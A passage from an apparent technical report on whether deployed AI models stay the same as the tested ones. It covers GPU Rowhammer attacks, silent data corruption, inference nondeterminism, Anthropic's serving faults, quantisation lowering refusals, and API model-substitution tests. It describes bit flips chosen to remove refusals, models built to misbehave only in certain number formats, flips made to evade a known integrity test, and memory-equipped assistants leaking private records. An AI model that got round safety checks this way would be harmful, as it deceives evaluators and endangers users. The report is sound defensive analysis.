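OpenSSL's developers replied that attacks from the same machine fall outside their threat model, and Go's developers considered the problem minor. The CRYSTALS team suggested running the code on the M1's slower cores, which lack the prefetcher, until the hardware changes. According to the researchers' *GoFetch* website, switching on DIT disables the prefetcher on the M3 but not on the M1 or M2. Cryptographic libraries can also use blinding, which mixes random values into the computation so that an attacker cannot control the intermediate results.

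A contract could cover this prefetcher by stating that the chip may reveal whether a loaded value looks like an address. Ordinary constant-time code would then correctly fail the check. But outsiders can add a leak to a contract only after they find it, and proofs based on the earlier contract do not cover that leak.

Covert channels, the routes by which stolen data leaves the processor, pose a similar problem. He and colleagues conclude that closing them one by one cannot work and that defences should block the forbidden access itself. Blocking access suits sandboxes. *Okapi*, a hardware design by Schmitz, Fadiheh and colleagues (2025), lets a thread read a memory page speculatively only after it has read that page normally, which slowed a standard set of benchmarks by 3.17% on average. Cryptographic code has to access its key, however, so there is no forbidden access to block, and Schmitz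 and colleagues exclude attacks like GoFetch from Okapi's scope.

For cryptography, the more promising route is for the vendor to publish a list of what its chips may leak and commit to keeping it. The vendor is then promising that nothing else will leak on present or future chips, and a new prefetcher that breaks this promise is a hardware fault. Outside measurements give weaker assurance. In March 2024, Chen and colleagues judged that a similar prefetcher in Intel's Raptor Lake chips was too selective for their attack. By December, follow-up work had found ways to leak information through Intel's prefetcher even when the value it follows is not a valid address.

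## Bit flips that change a neural network's weights in operation

Spectre and Meltdown reveal data in a computer's memory without altering it, but other hardware weaknesses can alter data, including a neural network's weights. While a network runs, its weights sit in the memory of a graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that does most AI computation. An attacker or a fault can change a weight through a bit flip, which turns a stored 0 into a 1 or the reverse. Anyone who tests a model and then copies its weights to a server assumes that the weights stay the same while the server runs the model.

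### Rowhammer

DRAM, the main memory of computers and GPUs, stores each bit as an electric charge in a cell, and the cells form rows. To read any part of a row, the chip activates the whole row, which slightly disturbs the charge in the rows beside it. Charge also leaks away on its own, so the memory controller refreshes every row many times a second. If a program activates one row often enough between two refreshes, a bit in a neighbouring row can flip. Security researchers call this Rowhammer.

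In a Rowhammer attack, the attacker's program only reads memory that belongs to it, so page-table permissions do not stop it. Spectre works on chips that follow their specification, but Rowhammer makes the hardware violate its specification, because no instruction set allows a read of one address to change the value at another.

Researchers found Rowhammer in ordinary computer memory more than a decade ago, and the attack has become easier as memory cells have shrunk. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) cites tests in which the number of activations needed to flip a bit fell from 139,000 in DDR3 memory to 10,000 in DDR4. Manufacturers added a circuit that tracks the rows a program activates most and refreshes their neighbours early. The circuit can track only a limited number of rows, so attackers overload it with decoy rows.

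### Why one bit matters more than the other fifteen

Many networks store each weight as a 16-bit floating-point number, a format called FP16. One bit gives the sign *s*. Five exponent bits form a number *e* from 0 to 31, and ten mantissa bits form a number *m* from 0 to 1,023. For ordinary values, the weight is

(−1)^*s* × 2^(*e* − 15) × (1 + *m*/1024).

A weight of 0.5 has *s* = 0, *m* = 0 and *e* = 14, which is 01110 in binary. If the top exponent bit flips, *e* becomes 11110, or 30, and the weight becomes 2^15 = 32,768. That is 65,536 times its old value. The other fifteen possible flips do far less:

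| Bit that flips | 0.5 becomes |
|---|---|
| Lowest mantissa bit | 0.5005 |
| Highest mantissa bit | 0.75 |
| Lowest exponent bit | 1 |
| Second exponent bit | 0.125 |
| Third exponent bit | 0.031 |
| Fourth exponent bit | 0.002 |
| Top exponent bit | 32,768 |
| Sign bit | −0.5 |

A network multiplies its inputs by weights and adds up the products, often thousands at a time. If one weight changes from 0.5 to 0.75, or even to zero, the sum barely changes. If it changes to 32,768, that one product dominates the sum, and the error passes to later layers. Every weight with a magnitude below 2 has a 0 in its top exponent bit, so only a flip from 0 to 1 can make it that large.

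Lin and colleagues cite an earlier simulation on image classifiers in which almost half of the weights were vulnerable to a flip of this bit. Since each weight has sixteen bits, roughly 3% of random flips in such a network would be ruinous. The figure may differ for large language models.

Integer formats limit how much a bit flip can change a stored weight. INT8 stores each weight as a whole number from −128 to 127, and a scale factor shared by many weights converts it back to the weight's approximate value. The number 64 is 01000000 in binary, and flipping the first bit gives 11000000, which stands for −64. A single flip changes the stored number by at most 128 and always leaves it within the format's normal range. The scale factors are usually floating-point numbers, and a flip that greatly changed one would corrupt all the weights that share it, but a network has far fewer scale factors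 than weights.

### GPUHammer: one flip, five broken classifiers

GPUHammer was the first Rowhammer attack on a separate graphics card. With error correction off, Lin and colleagues tested an NVIDIA RTX A6000 workstation card, an RTX 3080 in a laptop and an A100 in the cloud. They tested four memory banks on each card for about 30 hours per bank. The A6000 produced eight flips, at least one in every bank, and the other two cards produced none.

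The researchers could not say why the RTX 3080 and A100 showed no bit flips. The RTX 3080 uses the same type of memory as the A6000, GDDR6, but different chips. The A100 uses HBM2e, a stacked memory that also corrects single-bit errors inside the memory chip, which could have hidden any flips.

They then attacked five well-known image classifiers with FP16 weights on the A6000. The attacker and the victim took turns on the same card, as customers do in some cloud services, and the attacker arranged for the victim's weights to land on a memory location already known to flip. The researchers measured each classifier's accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of pictures in 1,000 categories, where random guessing would score 0.1%.

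| Network | Accuracy before | After a flip in the top exponent bit | After a flip in a mantissa bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.66% | 0.10% | 56.64% |
| VGG16 | 72.22% | 0.08% | 72.20% |
| ResNet50 | 80.26% | 0.08% | 80.24% |
| DenseNet161 | 77.20% | 0.08% | 77.20% |
| InceptionV3 | 69.92% | 0.04% | 69.84% |

These are worst cases, because the researchers reported the largest loss from 50 attempts with each flip. They moved the victim's data before each attempt so that the flip hit a different weight. All 50 attempts took about half an hour per network, but the networks lost more than 99% of their accuracy on average after only eight attempts with the flip in the exponent. The same attack did little to 32-bit versions of the networks, because none of the eight flips fell on the top exponent bit of a 32-bit weight.

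Bit flips that destroy all of a model's accuracy are easy to notice, so a safety tester would worry more about subtler changes. *LM-Fix* (Tahmasivand, Zahran and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which a few chosen flips removed a language model's trained refusals of harmful requests.

### Error correction and its price

The standard defence is error-correcting memory (ECC), which stores extra check bits with each block of data. Textbook codes of this type choose the check bits so that any two valid blocks differ in at least four bits. If one bit flips, the damaged block is one bit away from the original and at least three from any other valid block, so the memory controller can restore it. If two bits flip, the block may be equally close to several valid ones, and the controller can report an error but not repair it. After three flips, the block may be one bit away from the wrong valid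 block, in which case the controller flips a fourth bit and produces that wrong block.

On the A6000, ECC is optional and off by default. Lin and colleagues found that turning it on slowed machine-learning programs by 3–10%, and it uses 6.5% of the card's memory. In July 2025 NVIDIA responded to GPUHammer with a security notice. According to TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack*, the company advised owners of its workstation and data-centre cards to make sure ECC was on. Some newer cards also correct errors automatically inside the memory chips.

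Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) found in *GPUBreach* that two cloud providers offered A6000 and A4000 cards with ECC off by default, despite the advice to enable it.

### GPUBreach: correct weights, altered code

GPUBreach also assumes that ECC is off, but it targets the GPU's page tables rather than weights. The GPU keeps these tables in the same memory as users' data. The attack flips a bit in an entry of the attacker's own page table, so that the entry points to another part of a page table. The attacker can then write new entries and so read or change anything in the GPU's memory.

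Lin and colleagues used this access to steal secret keys from NVIDIA's library for quantum-resistant cryptography and to copy a language model's weights. They also changed a single branch instruction in cuBLAS, the NVIDIA library that multiplies matrices for neural networks. This change reduced classifiers' accuracy from as high as 80% to 0%. The attack did not alter the classifiers' weights, so comparing them with the original file would not have detected it.

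The attack can also spread from the GPU to the computer that hosts it. Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* reports that two other teams independently took control of a host's memory through two NVIDIA Ampere cards. Their attacks work only if the IOMMU, the hardware that limits which parts of main memory a device can reach, is off. GPUBreach gained full control of the host even with the IOMMU on.

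### GPUThor: attacking cards with ECC on

Turning on ECC protects against Rowhammer as long as attackers flip at most one bit per block. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) showed that they can flip more. In 2025 it had been reasonable to expect otherwise, since only eight flips had been found in four banks of the A6000. The *GPUThor* attack activates the rows beside its target much more often than the decoy rows, whereas GPUHammer activated them all equally.

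With ECC off, GPUThor produced between 72,000 and 377,000 flips per gigabyte on four Ampere workstation cards. On the A6000, the number of flips per bank rose from 2 to 14,311. At that density, some flips fall in the same 16-byte block, the size that the researchers infer NVIDIA's ECC protects. Across the four cards, they found 387 cases of two flips in one block and two cases of three.

The researchers could test with ECC enabled only on the A6000, because the cloud provider hosting the other cards did not offer that option. In four banks, they caused 94 errors that ECC detected but could not correct, about one per hour. Each stopped all work on the GPU until someone reset it. They also found one silent corruption, in which three bits flipped but the hardware recorded a corrected error, so a program could keep using the wrong data.

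ECC thus turned 94 of 95 uncorrected errors into crashes that an operator would notice. But Lin and colleagues used the silent corruption to alter a page table and gain full control of the host computer, with the IOMMU on. They also exploited the errors that ECC detected. After such an error the GPU keeps running for up to 10 milliseconds, which was long enough to take over a host whose IOMMU was off. Preparation took about four days and the attack itself less than two minutes. Once an attacker controls the page tables, ECC offers no protection, because the attacker's changes to weights or code are ordinary writes and the memory stores matching check bits for them.

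The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* says the attack takes over a machine through any of four cards with ECC enabled. The paper demonstrates this only on the A6000. The Next Web also dates NVIDIA's new security notice to 21 August 2026 and expects the attack code to become public on 15 November.

OSG (2026), a consortium that pools computing power for research, passed on to its members NVIDIA's new advice that administrators keep ECC on, also turn on the IOMMU, and not treat ECC as "a complete mitigation by itself". A driver update does not fully solve the problem because the flaw is in the memory chips. NVIDIA also recommends using data-centre cards where security matters more, and monitoring memory errors. However, Lin and colleagues found that the GPU's counter of corrected errors largely stops after a few thousand, and a silent corruption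 does not trigger the mechanism that retires faulty rows.

The attack caused no flips on the other cards Lin and colleagues tried, including the data-centre cards A30, L4 and L40 and the newer Ada generation of workstation cards. They tested one gigabyte of memory on each and do not know whether these cards are immune or only need a different pattern of activations. The cards may still prove vulnerable, since better methods raised the A6000's flip count more than 7,000-fold in about a year.

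### Chips that compute wrongly without reporting it

Hardware errors also occur without an attacker. Silent data corruption is an error in which a chip produces a wrong result and nothing reports it. *SiliFuzz* (2021), a Google paper, explains that such errors can be worse than crashes because most server software can recover from a crash but not from wrong data that nobody noticed. A manufacturing defect often affects only one of a chip's cores, so Google ran the same generated test programs on many cores and looked for a core whose results differed from the rest.

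Meta, then called Facebook, began investigating silent data corruption in 2018. By the time it published *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (2021), its engineers had identified hundreds of faulty processors in its data centres. The faults came from the chips themselves, and the engineers could reproduce them, unlike the random bit flips that radiation causes.

ECC does not catch a processor's arithmetic errors, because it only protects stored data. If a processor multiplies two correct numbers and gets a wrong answer, it stores that answer with valid check bits.

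Figures for AI systems are scarcer. *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026), a paper about how computers save data, attributes to Meta an estimate that about one machine in 1,000 is affected, and says to expect a corruption every one to two weeks in large training runs. These numbers are second-hand and best read as orders of magnitude. If one machine in 1,000 were faulty, a training run on 2,000 machines would have an 86% chance of including at least one faulty machine. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026), on Meta's AMD machines, reports that silent corruption was among the new failures Meta had to resolve before the rate of failed training runs fell to less than half of its peak.

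Accidental errors also look different from the single flips in the worked example. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) describes simulations of faults in the circuits of a production-class GPU, which took more than three million hours of simulator time. Some faults turned results into zero, infinity or "not a number", the code for an undefined result. Others flipped bits, and most of those flipped several at once. Experiments that flip one random bit therefore do not represent typical faults in a GPU's calculations very well.

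During training, a wrong result can enter the weights, which every later update builds on. *LLM-PRISM* (2026), a study of permanent GPU faults, warns that small deviations can compound this way and describes the cumulative effect as largely unexplored. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) found that faults in a single GPU can significantly damage training, and that some bit positions and stages of the computation are more sensitive than others. It did not test how damage spreads among the thousands of GPUs in a large run.

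*TrainSDC* (2026) describes one way to catch such errors. Before a training step changes the weights, the system recomputes part of the network's attention calculation and runs a second check on the results. If either raises an alarm, it repeats the step. In tests, it detected 71% of deliberately injected faults in a model with about a billion weights and 63% in a smaller one, and it raised one false alarm in 1,628 steps without faults. When a fault corrupted 100,000 numbers, the system caught 86% and 78% of cases in the two models, but when a fault corrupted ten, it caught only 43% and 41%.

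### Attacks and accidents compared

Accidental bit flips become likely when enough hardware runs for long enough, and they are close to certain for a company with tens of thousands of GPUs. A Rowhammer attack requires a card with vulnerable memory and an attacker who can run programs on the same GPU as the victim, or at least on the same machine. GPUHammer, by Lin and colleagues, notes that some ways of sharing NVIDIA's data-centre cards keep customers in separate memory banks, which prevents the attack on weights. TechSpot reported in 2025 that nobody was actively exploiting the flaw.

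Deliberate changes to a model are rarer than accidental errors but pose a greater threat to the validity of a safety evaluation. An accident hits an arbitrary bit or calculation. Most such errors change nothing that a user would notice, and the worst tend to ruin the output so thoroughly that somebody investigates. Random errors are extremely unlikely to remove a model's refusals and leave its other abilities intact, but an attacker can search for changes that do exactly that. Accidents during training are an exception, because they can leave a defect that nobody thinks to look for.

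### Detecting changed weights

One remedy is a checksum, a short number calculated from a block of data that almost certainly changes if any bit of the data does. A server can store a checksum of the tested weights and recompute it later to detect a flip in any weight, whether or not the flip affects the output. However, the server has to read all the weights for each check, and checking only when the model loads misses later flips. Because a checksum tests only the stored weights, it would also miss the altered matrix library in GPUBreach and a core that multiplies wrongly.

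A canary input covers more. The operator regularly gives the model a fixed input and compares the result with a stored answer. Comparing only the words the model produces will miss small changes, because the model may produce the same word even when the numbers used to choose it have changed.

LM-Fix checks the model after each user's request, before the server sends the answer. The model processes a fixed test text of about 200 tokens (words or pieces of words) and produces one more token. LM-Fix then compares the output of the last layer with a reference it stored when the model was known to be sound, and counts any difference as a fault. Because the comparison is exact, the same computation has to give identical numbers every time.

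Tahmasivand and colleagues injected random bit flips into several language models. LM-Fix caught more than 94% of single flips and nearly all multiple flips, and it increased running time by about 1% to 7.7%, roughly as much as ECC does on the A6000. A flip in an early layer tends to show up because every later layer processes its effects. The flips that LM-Fix misses don't change the output for the test text, but they might change the output for other texts.

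LM-Fix can also repair the weights without reloading the model. It first clears the cache, in case the fault is there. If the fault persists, it finds the damaged layer by comparing each layer's output with a stored reference, identifies the wrong rows and columns of its weight matrix, and solves linear equations for the original values. It can restore up to 50 weights per layer. The repair method needs extra data equal to 1.9–5% of the model's size and is more than 100 times faster than reloading.

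The method runs after the model has written its answer, so it can miss a fault that corrupts the answer but disappears before the test. An attacker who knows the test text could also look for flips that do not affect the test's result, and one who controls the GPU's memory might alter the stored reference. Tahmasivand and colleagues suggest that operators can run the check less often because Rowhammer is slow, citing GPUHammer's 30 hours per memory bank. GPUThor has since cut the search for a usable flip to less than a minute on cards with ECC off, so that advice no longer holds for those cards.

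### "The deployed weights are the tested weights"

How far an operator can rely on this claim depends on the machine. It is very probably true on a data-centre card with ECC on and no other users' programs running, and regular checksums would give direct evidence for it. On a shared Ampere workstation card with ECC off, it is true only as long as no other user attacks the card. The operator may not know which card a cloud provider has assigned, or whether ECC is on.

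A model can also have a problem when its deployed weights match the tested weights. If a faulty chip corrupted the weights during training, the testers examined the corrupted weights and may have missed the defect. If an attacker changes the matrix library, or one core in the server multiplies wrongly, the model behaves differently from the one the testers saw, although its weights are the same.

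A tester needs the deployed system to compute the same function as the tested one. In practice this requires identical weights, and the code and chip must also work correctly. Comparing outputs exactly, as LM-Fix does, checks the weights, code and chip together, but only for the inputs that are run and only where a correct system always produces the same numbers.

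## The same weights run by different compilers, number formats and chips

Most language-model services do not produce exactly the same numbers every time, because a file of weights leaves much of the computation open.

### From a weights file to a reply

To get a reply from a weights file, an operator needs a number format, which determines how precisely the chip stores and multiplies the weights. A compiler translates the network's operations into instructions for a particular chip. Numerical routines called kernels, which are unrelated to an operating system's kernel, then carry out the large multiplications and sums. Serving software processes requests from several users together in a batch. The network outputs a probability for every possible next token, and sampling code picks one. A temperature setting controls how random the pick is, and at temperature 0 the code always picks the most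 probable token.

Two operators who load the same weights can use different compilers, number formats and chips. In *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Yuan et al. (2025) varied the hardware, software and precision in controlled experiments and measured when a model's outputs diverged. They found that reproducing a result depends on precision, which evaluators often neglect.

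### The order of a sum

Some of the differences come from arithmetic. A 32-bit floating-point number has 24 binary digits of precision, so near 100,000,000 the format can represent only every eighth whole number. Adding 0.1 to 100,000,000 therefore gives 100,000,000 again, and the order of a three-number sum changes the result:

(0.1 + 100,000,000) − 100,000,000 = 0

0.1 + (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) = 0.1

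Both results are correct under the rules of the format. In a larger example from Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), adding the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders produced 102 different totals. In a language model, the order of addition depends on how a routine divides the work among the chip's cores.

### Replies that depend on other users

Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, disagrees with the many engineers who think a language model's replies vary because GPU cores finish in an unpredictable order. Its researchers multiplied the same two large matrices 1,000 times on a GPU and got identical results to the last bit. They explain that the routines a model uses to produce a reply normally do not depend on which core finishes first.

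The results do depend on the size of the batch. With a large batch, each core can compute complete sums on its own. With a small batch, some cores would be idle, so the routine splits a single sum among several cores and adds up the partial totals, which changes the order of addition. The batch size varies with how many other people are using the service, which a user can't see or control.

To measure the effect, the researchers sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature 0. They got 80 different replies, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

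They then rewrote the routines so that the order of addition no longer depended on the batch, and all 1,000 replies were identical. In a separate speed test on a smaller model, the new routines took 42 seconds instead of the usual 26, though the researchers had not tried hard to speed them up. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how the developers of SGLang, a widely used serving program, built on this work to offer reproducible replies. Results can still differ between GPU models or software versions.

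Differences this small can matter during training. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own replies, and the software that generates the replies often computes slightly different probabilities from the software that updates the weights. Thinking Machines Lab found that training collapsed partway through when the lab ignored this mismatch, but ran smoothly when the two computations matched exactly or the lab corrected for the difference mathematically.

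### Three faults in Anthropic's servers

Anthropic serves its Claude models on NVIDIA's GPUs, Amazon's Trainium chips and Google's TPUs. In August and September 2025, three infrastructure faults made some replies worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) gives the dates and, for one fault, the share of requests affected.

| Fault | Began | Models | Share of requests | Fixed |
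|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to servers set up for longer inputs | 5 August | Sonnet 4 | 0.8% at first, 16% in the worst hour | 4 September, on all platforms by 18 September |
| An optimisation made unsuitable tokens likely | 25 August | Opus 4, Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4 | Not given | 2 September |
| A compiler fault affected token selection | 25–26 August | Haiku 3.5, possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | Not given | 4 September (Haiku 3.5), 12 September (Opus 3) |

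The first fault grew much worse on 29 August, after a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic among its servers. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, its programming tool, during the period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Later messages in a conversation tended to go to the same server, so some users were affected much more than others. The second fault occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions.

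The compiler fault had a longer history. Claude computes token probabilities as 16-bit numbers, but part of a TPU works natively in 32 bits, so Google's XLA compiler by default converts some operations to 32 bits to save time. Two parts of the sampling code therefore ran at different precisions and sometimes disagreed about which token was most probable, and the correct one disappeared from the candidates. Anthropic noticed the missing tokens at temperature 0 in December 2024 and added a workaround.

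In August 2025 Anthropic's engineers rewrote the code to remove the mismatch and took out the workaround, which they thought was no longer necessary. The workaround had been hiding a second fault. The code used a fast approximate method to find the most probable tokens. It should have made mistakes only about unlikely tokens, but for certain batch sizes and model configurations it returned completely wrong results. The fault appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before or after it, and on whether debugging tools were on. Anthropic switched to an exact method and accepted a small loss of efficiency.

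Before deploying a change, Anthropic normally runs benchmarks and safety evaluations and tries the change on a small group of users. These checks missed the faults partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so benchmark scores barely change. The evaluations were also noisy, and the symptoms differed between platforms. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the affected conversations. Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic didn't start investigating until late in the month, when complaints had become more frequent. It has since promised more sensitive evaluations and continuous testing on the servers that customers use.

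This is Anthropic's own account. It covers the quality of answers and gives no figures on whether refusals of harmful requests changed. It does show that a developer with full access to its own system can test a model and then serve some users something different for weeks without any alarm.

### What rounding does to refusals

Quantisation changes the computation more than batching does, because it rounds almost every weight. Chat models on laptops and phones are usually 4-bit copies (Kaya, 2026, *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*). One common method divides the weights into groups of 64 and rounds each weight to one of 16 evenly spaced values that cover its group's range. If a group runs from −0.8 to 0.7, the values are 0.1 apart and a weight of 0.234 becomes 0.2, a rounding error of −0.034.

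People who make such copies mostly check that the model is still capable. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, tested whether that check can replace a safety test, using 51 combinations of six small models and various formats. In nine of them, text quality fell by at most 2 percentage points or improved, while refusals of harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 points. The largest drop in refusals was in a 4-bit copy of Llama 3.2 1B, whose quality score rose by 8 points. Seven of the nine used AWQ or GPTQ, which use sample data to choose the rounded values. The refusal rate changed by less than 3 points in copies with five to eight bits per weight in GGUF, a popular file format for running models locally.

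AI models judged the answers in this study, and no people checked the labels. A second, stronger judge relabelled 11,470 answers without overturning any of the nine cases. None of the models was larger than about 7 billion weights.

Kaya investigated why such copies change, using three models with 3 to 4 billion weights and an 8-bit copy as a baseline for noise. The 8-bit copy changed the judged outcome for 3% to 10% of prompts, but changes in the two directions nearly cancelled out, so the overall rate hardly moved. A changed answer to a single prompt is therefore poor evidence that quantisation has affected safety.

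Kaya then ran two tests on 4-bit copies. In one, Kaya wrote the first eight tokens of a compliant reply to a harmful request and measured how often the model continued to comply. In the other, the models answered 400 jailbreak prompts, which are designed to get around refusals. The table gives the change in harmful or compliant replies from the 16-bit original, in percentage points.

| Test | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-4B |
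|---|---|---|---|
| Reply started for the model | +6.2 | 0.0 | −1.6 |
| Jailbreak prompts | −2.3 | −10.3 | +3.8 |

Only the +6.2 and −10.3 changes were statistically significant. The Qwen2.5-3B change was higher when measured with human labels, at 19.4 points, but the interval ran from 6 to 33 and Kaya did all the labelling. The Llama copy also refused more harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, so it had not simply become safer.

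To find out whether any change of the same size would have had the same effect, Kaya built copies with other errors. One reversed every rounding error, so that the weight of 0.234 became 0.268 instead of 0.2. Others shuffled the errors within each group or replaced them with random noise. The shuffled and random versions moved the models in both directions, with an average effect close to zero. The reversed version moved each model the opposite way from the real copy, though neither change was significant on its own. Doubling or halving the real error roughly doubled or halved the effect. Half the error was enough to lower Llama's compliance by 5.8 points, though a standard check of how well the copy predicts text would probably not have detected a change.

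Kadadekar and Kaya got different results on Llama 3.2 3B. In Kadadekar's tests, an AWQ copy refused 23 points less often than the original. In Kaya's tests, an AWQ copy complied with jailbreaks about as often as the original, and a GPTQ copy complied 5 points less often. The prompts were different, but Kaya's experiments suggest that rounding errors may also explain the gap. Each copy has its own pattern of these errors, so a result for one copy is weak evidence about another, even of the same model at the same number of bits. Kaya recommends using 8-bit copies where memory allows, and otherwise comparing each copy with its original.

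Someone who controls the weights can also build a model that behaves well in one number format and badly in another.

### Checking a model from its replies

Customers who reach a model through a provider's API, the interface through which their programs send requests, usually cannot see the number format or the sampling code. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, proposed a statistical check that needs only the replies. The customer collects replies to the same prompts from the API and from a trusted copy of the model. The similarity *k* of two replies is the number of positions at which they have the same token or character. The test statistic is

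average *k* within the trusted replies + average *k* within the API's replies − 2 × average *k* between the two sets.

If two trusted replies match in 12 positions on average, two API replies also match in 12, and a trusted reply and an API reply match in only 9, the statistic is 12 + 12 − 2 × 9 = 6 (the published version rescales *k*). It should be close to zero if both sets come from the same distribution. To set a threshold, the customer calculates the statistic many times with both sets drawn from the trusted copy.

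In simulations with ten replies per prompt, the test detected a median of 77.4% of changes such as quantisation to 8 or 4 bits and watermarking, which adds a hidden statistical pattern to the text. It was much worse at telling 16-bit from 32-bit weights. In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues checked 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models, accepting either precision. Eleven failed, and each check cost less than a dollar. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B differed from Meta's weights about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different company's model, did.

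A failed test shows that the replies differ in distribution, which doesn't necessarily make them worse or less safe. At the time, only two of the nine providers disclosed changes that could alter the output. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together AI, a provider whose endpoints all passed.

Honest providers also differ in their temperatures, repetition penalties and hidden instructions. *AgentProv* (2026) reports that hidden instructions can cause text-based tests to indicate falsely that an honest provider has substituted a model. It instead compares which tools a model calls when working as an agent, a choice that the instructions affect much less.

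*API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, defines an honest provider as one that uses any configuration from a list of acceptable ones. It recalibrates two older tests, Gao and colleagues' test and a rank test, to tolerate the whole list. The rank test, as *DiFR* (2025) explains, compares each API reply with about 100 replies from a local copy. With 200 requests, neither test ever detected a provider that answered 10% of them with a cheaper model. This was a hard case, and the developers of a rival method had adapted the tests, but the result shows how much a wide definition of "the same model" can reduce a test's sensitivity.

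The new method scores how surprising each reply is under the claimed model, adjusts for any shift that affects all the replies, and counts those that remain very surprising. It wrongly flagged honest providers at most 6.9% of the time across 26 endpoints. In 13 of 16 tests, it detected 10% substitution at least 69% of the time. It almost never detected one older model from the same family, which the model's own developer served under ordinary user settings. The adjustment is also a drawback for safety testing, because it removes the effect of a change that makes all replies slightly different.

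Some developers publish test suites for the companies that host their models. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, found that Kimi K2 performed inconsistently across providers. Its *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* describes an open benchmark that mainly tests tool calls. A later version, in Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, includes reference scores from the company's own API, such as 98.4 on a mathematics competition and 91.0 on reading text in images. A provider that scores well below these probably has a fault, but one that matches them may still run a copy that refuses less, since Kadadekar found that refusals collapsed in copies that kept their quality. A customer could instead run Gao and colleagues' test on harmful requests, because it works with any prompts.

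### What counts as the same model

These checks rest on different ideas of what "the same model" means. Some AI safety researchers proposed a formal definition of a substrate in 2026 that makes the choice explicit. It has four parts:

- The language is everything the system can accept. For a language model, this is the input text, in tokens, together with the weights.
- The semantics map assigns a behaviour to each item in the language, such as a probability for every possible next token.
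- The resource profile covers limits such as time, memory and numerical precision.
- The observable interface determines which parts of the behaviour an evaluator can see.

The definition describes Anthropic's compiler fault more precisely than the phrase "the model got worse" does. The weights, which are part of the language, were the same. The fault was in the semantics map, because the compiled code chose a different token from the same weights and prompt. It appeared only at some batch sizes, which are part of the resource profile. The benchmark scores, which were the interface, were too coarse to reveal it.

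The definition also requires an evaluator to say which behaviours count. In the example given with it, small networks of two designs learned to add two numbers from 0 to 58 and give the remainder after division by 59. One design found the answer by adding angles on a circle, the other by locating the midpoint between two points on it. Both always answered correctly. The proposed measure of similarity depends on how far the two designs' sets of behaviours overlap. It is 1 if behaviour means the final answer, but 0 if behaviour means the scores that a network gives to every candidate answer. The substrate in this example includes the network's architecture, since the two designs use the attention mechanism differently.

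The measure counts only exact matches, so a quantised copy whose probabilities differ in the sixth decimal place scores 0, the same as an unrelated model. Gao and colleagues' statistic is more useful for quantised copies because it grows with the size of the difference.

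## Safety claims that assume the weights do not change

Bit flips and compiler faults change a model without its operator's consent. Operators also change their systems on purpose, and those changes can make a safety test just as outdated.

### What frozen weights buy

Most developers train a language model, test it, and serve the same weights until the next release. Telling a chatbot that it did well does not change its weights, as Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains. One obstacle to learning from users is catastrophic forgetting, in which a network trained on new material tends to overwrite what it learned before.

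If a model's weights are frozen, a laboratory can test the model once and rely on the result in millions of conversations. Gabe Goodhart says in IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory*, "If it worked yesterday, it should work today." Anyone can identify the tested model by its hash, a checksum of the weights file. Each conversation also starts afresh, so a mistake in one cannot affect the next.

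A claim that the tested model is safe in use therefore assumes the same weights, the same starting state and the same surroundings, meaning the tools and software that the model works with. A hash checks only the weights. This leaves out a lot in the case of agents, systems in which a model carries out tasks on its own using tools. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, describe an agent as

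θ = (M, mem, T, W),

where M is the model, mem its stored memory, T its tools and W its workflow. After each task, the agent may replace θ with θ′ = *f*(θ, τ, *r*), where τ is the record of what it did and *r* is the feedback. Three of the four parts can change without any effect on the hash.

### Memory that outlasts a conversation

Many agents now store past solutions and user preferences, and retrieve a few of these records before each action. *DriftGuard* (2026) calls such memory a standard component of agents in commercial use. *Learning on the Job* (2026) treats memory as something to train while the weights stay frozen. An agent's starting state can therefore change even when its weights and surroundings stay the same.

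Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Remembering More, Risking More*, tested whether ordinary memory makes an agent less safe when no attacker is involved. They simulated office assistants for a medical practice and a university registrar, with about 4,000 interactions each, and used real mailboxes from the energy company Enron. Counting violations over time would have misled them. On one Enron mailbox, the count rose even for an assistant without memory, because the emails grew more sensitive as the company approached collapse.

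They therefore copied the memory every 200 interactions and gave the assistant the same 40 requests each time, without letting it store them. They also ran each request with no memory. A violation counted as memory-induced only if an AI judge found the answer with memory unsafe and the answer without it safe, and the unsafe content matched a stored record. For example, an assistant might put one diabetic patient's details into a reply to another.

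In the simulated offices, the violation rate reached about 30–50% for designs that search widely through old records, but mostly stayed at 10–20% for a design that keeps only recent messages. The upward trend remained after the researchers shuffled the order of the interactions, so the accumulated content was the main cause. These rates overstate what users would see, because the researchers chose requests that had already caused a violation in a pilot run. Randomly chosen requests showed the same trend at lower rates.

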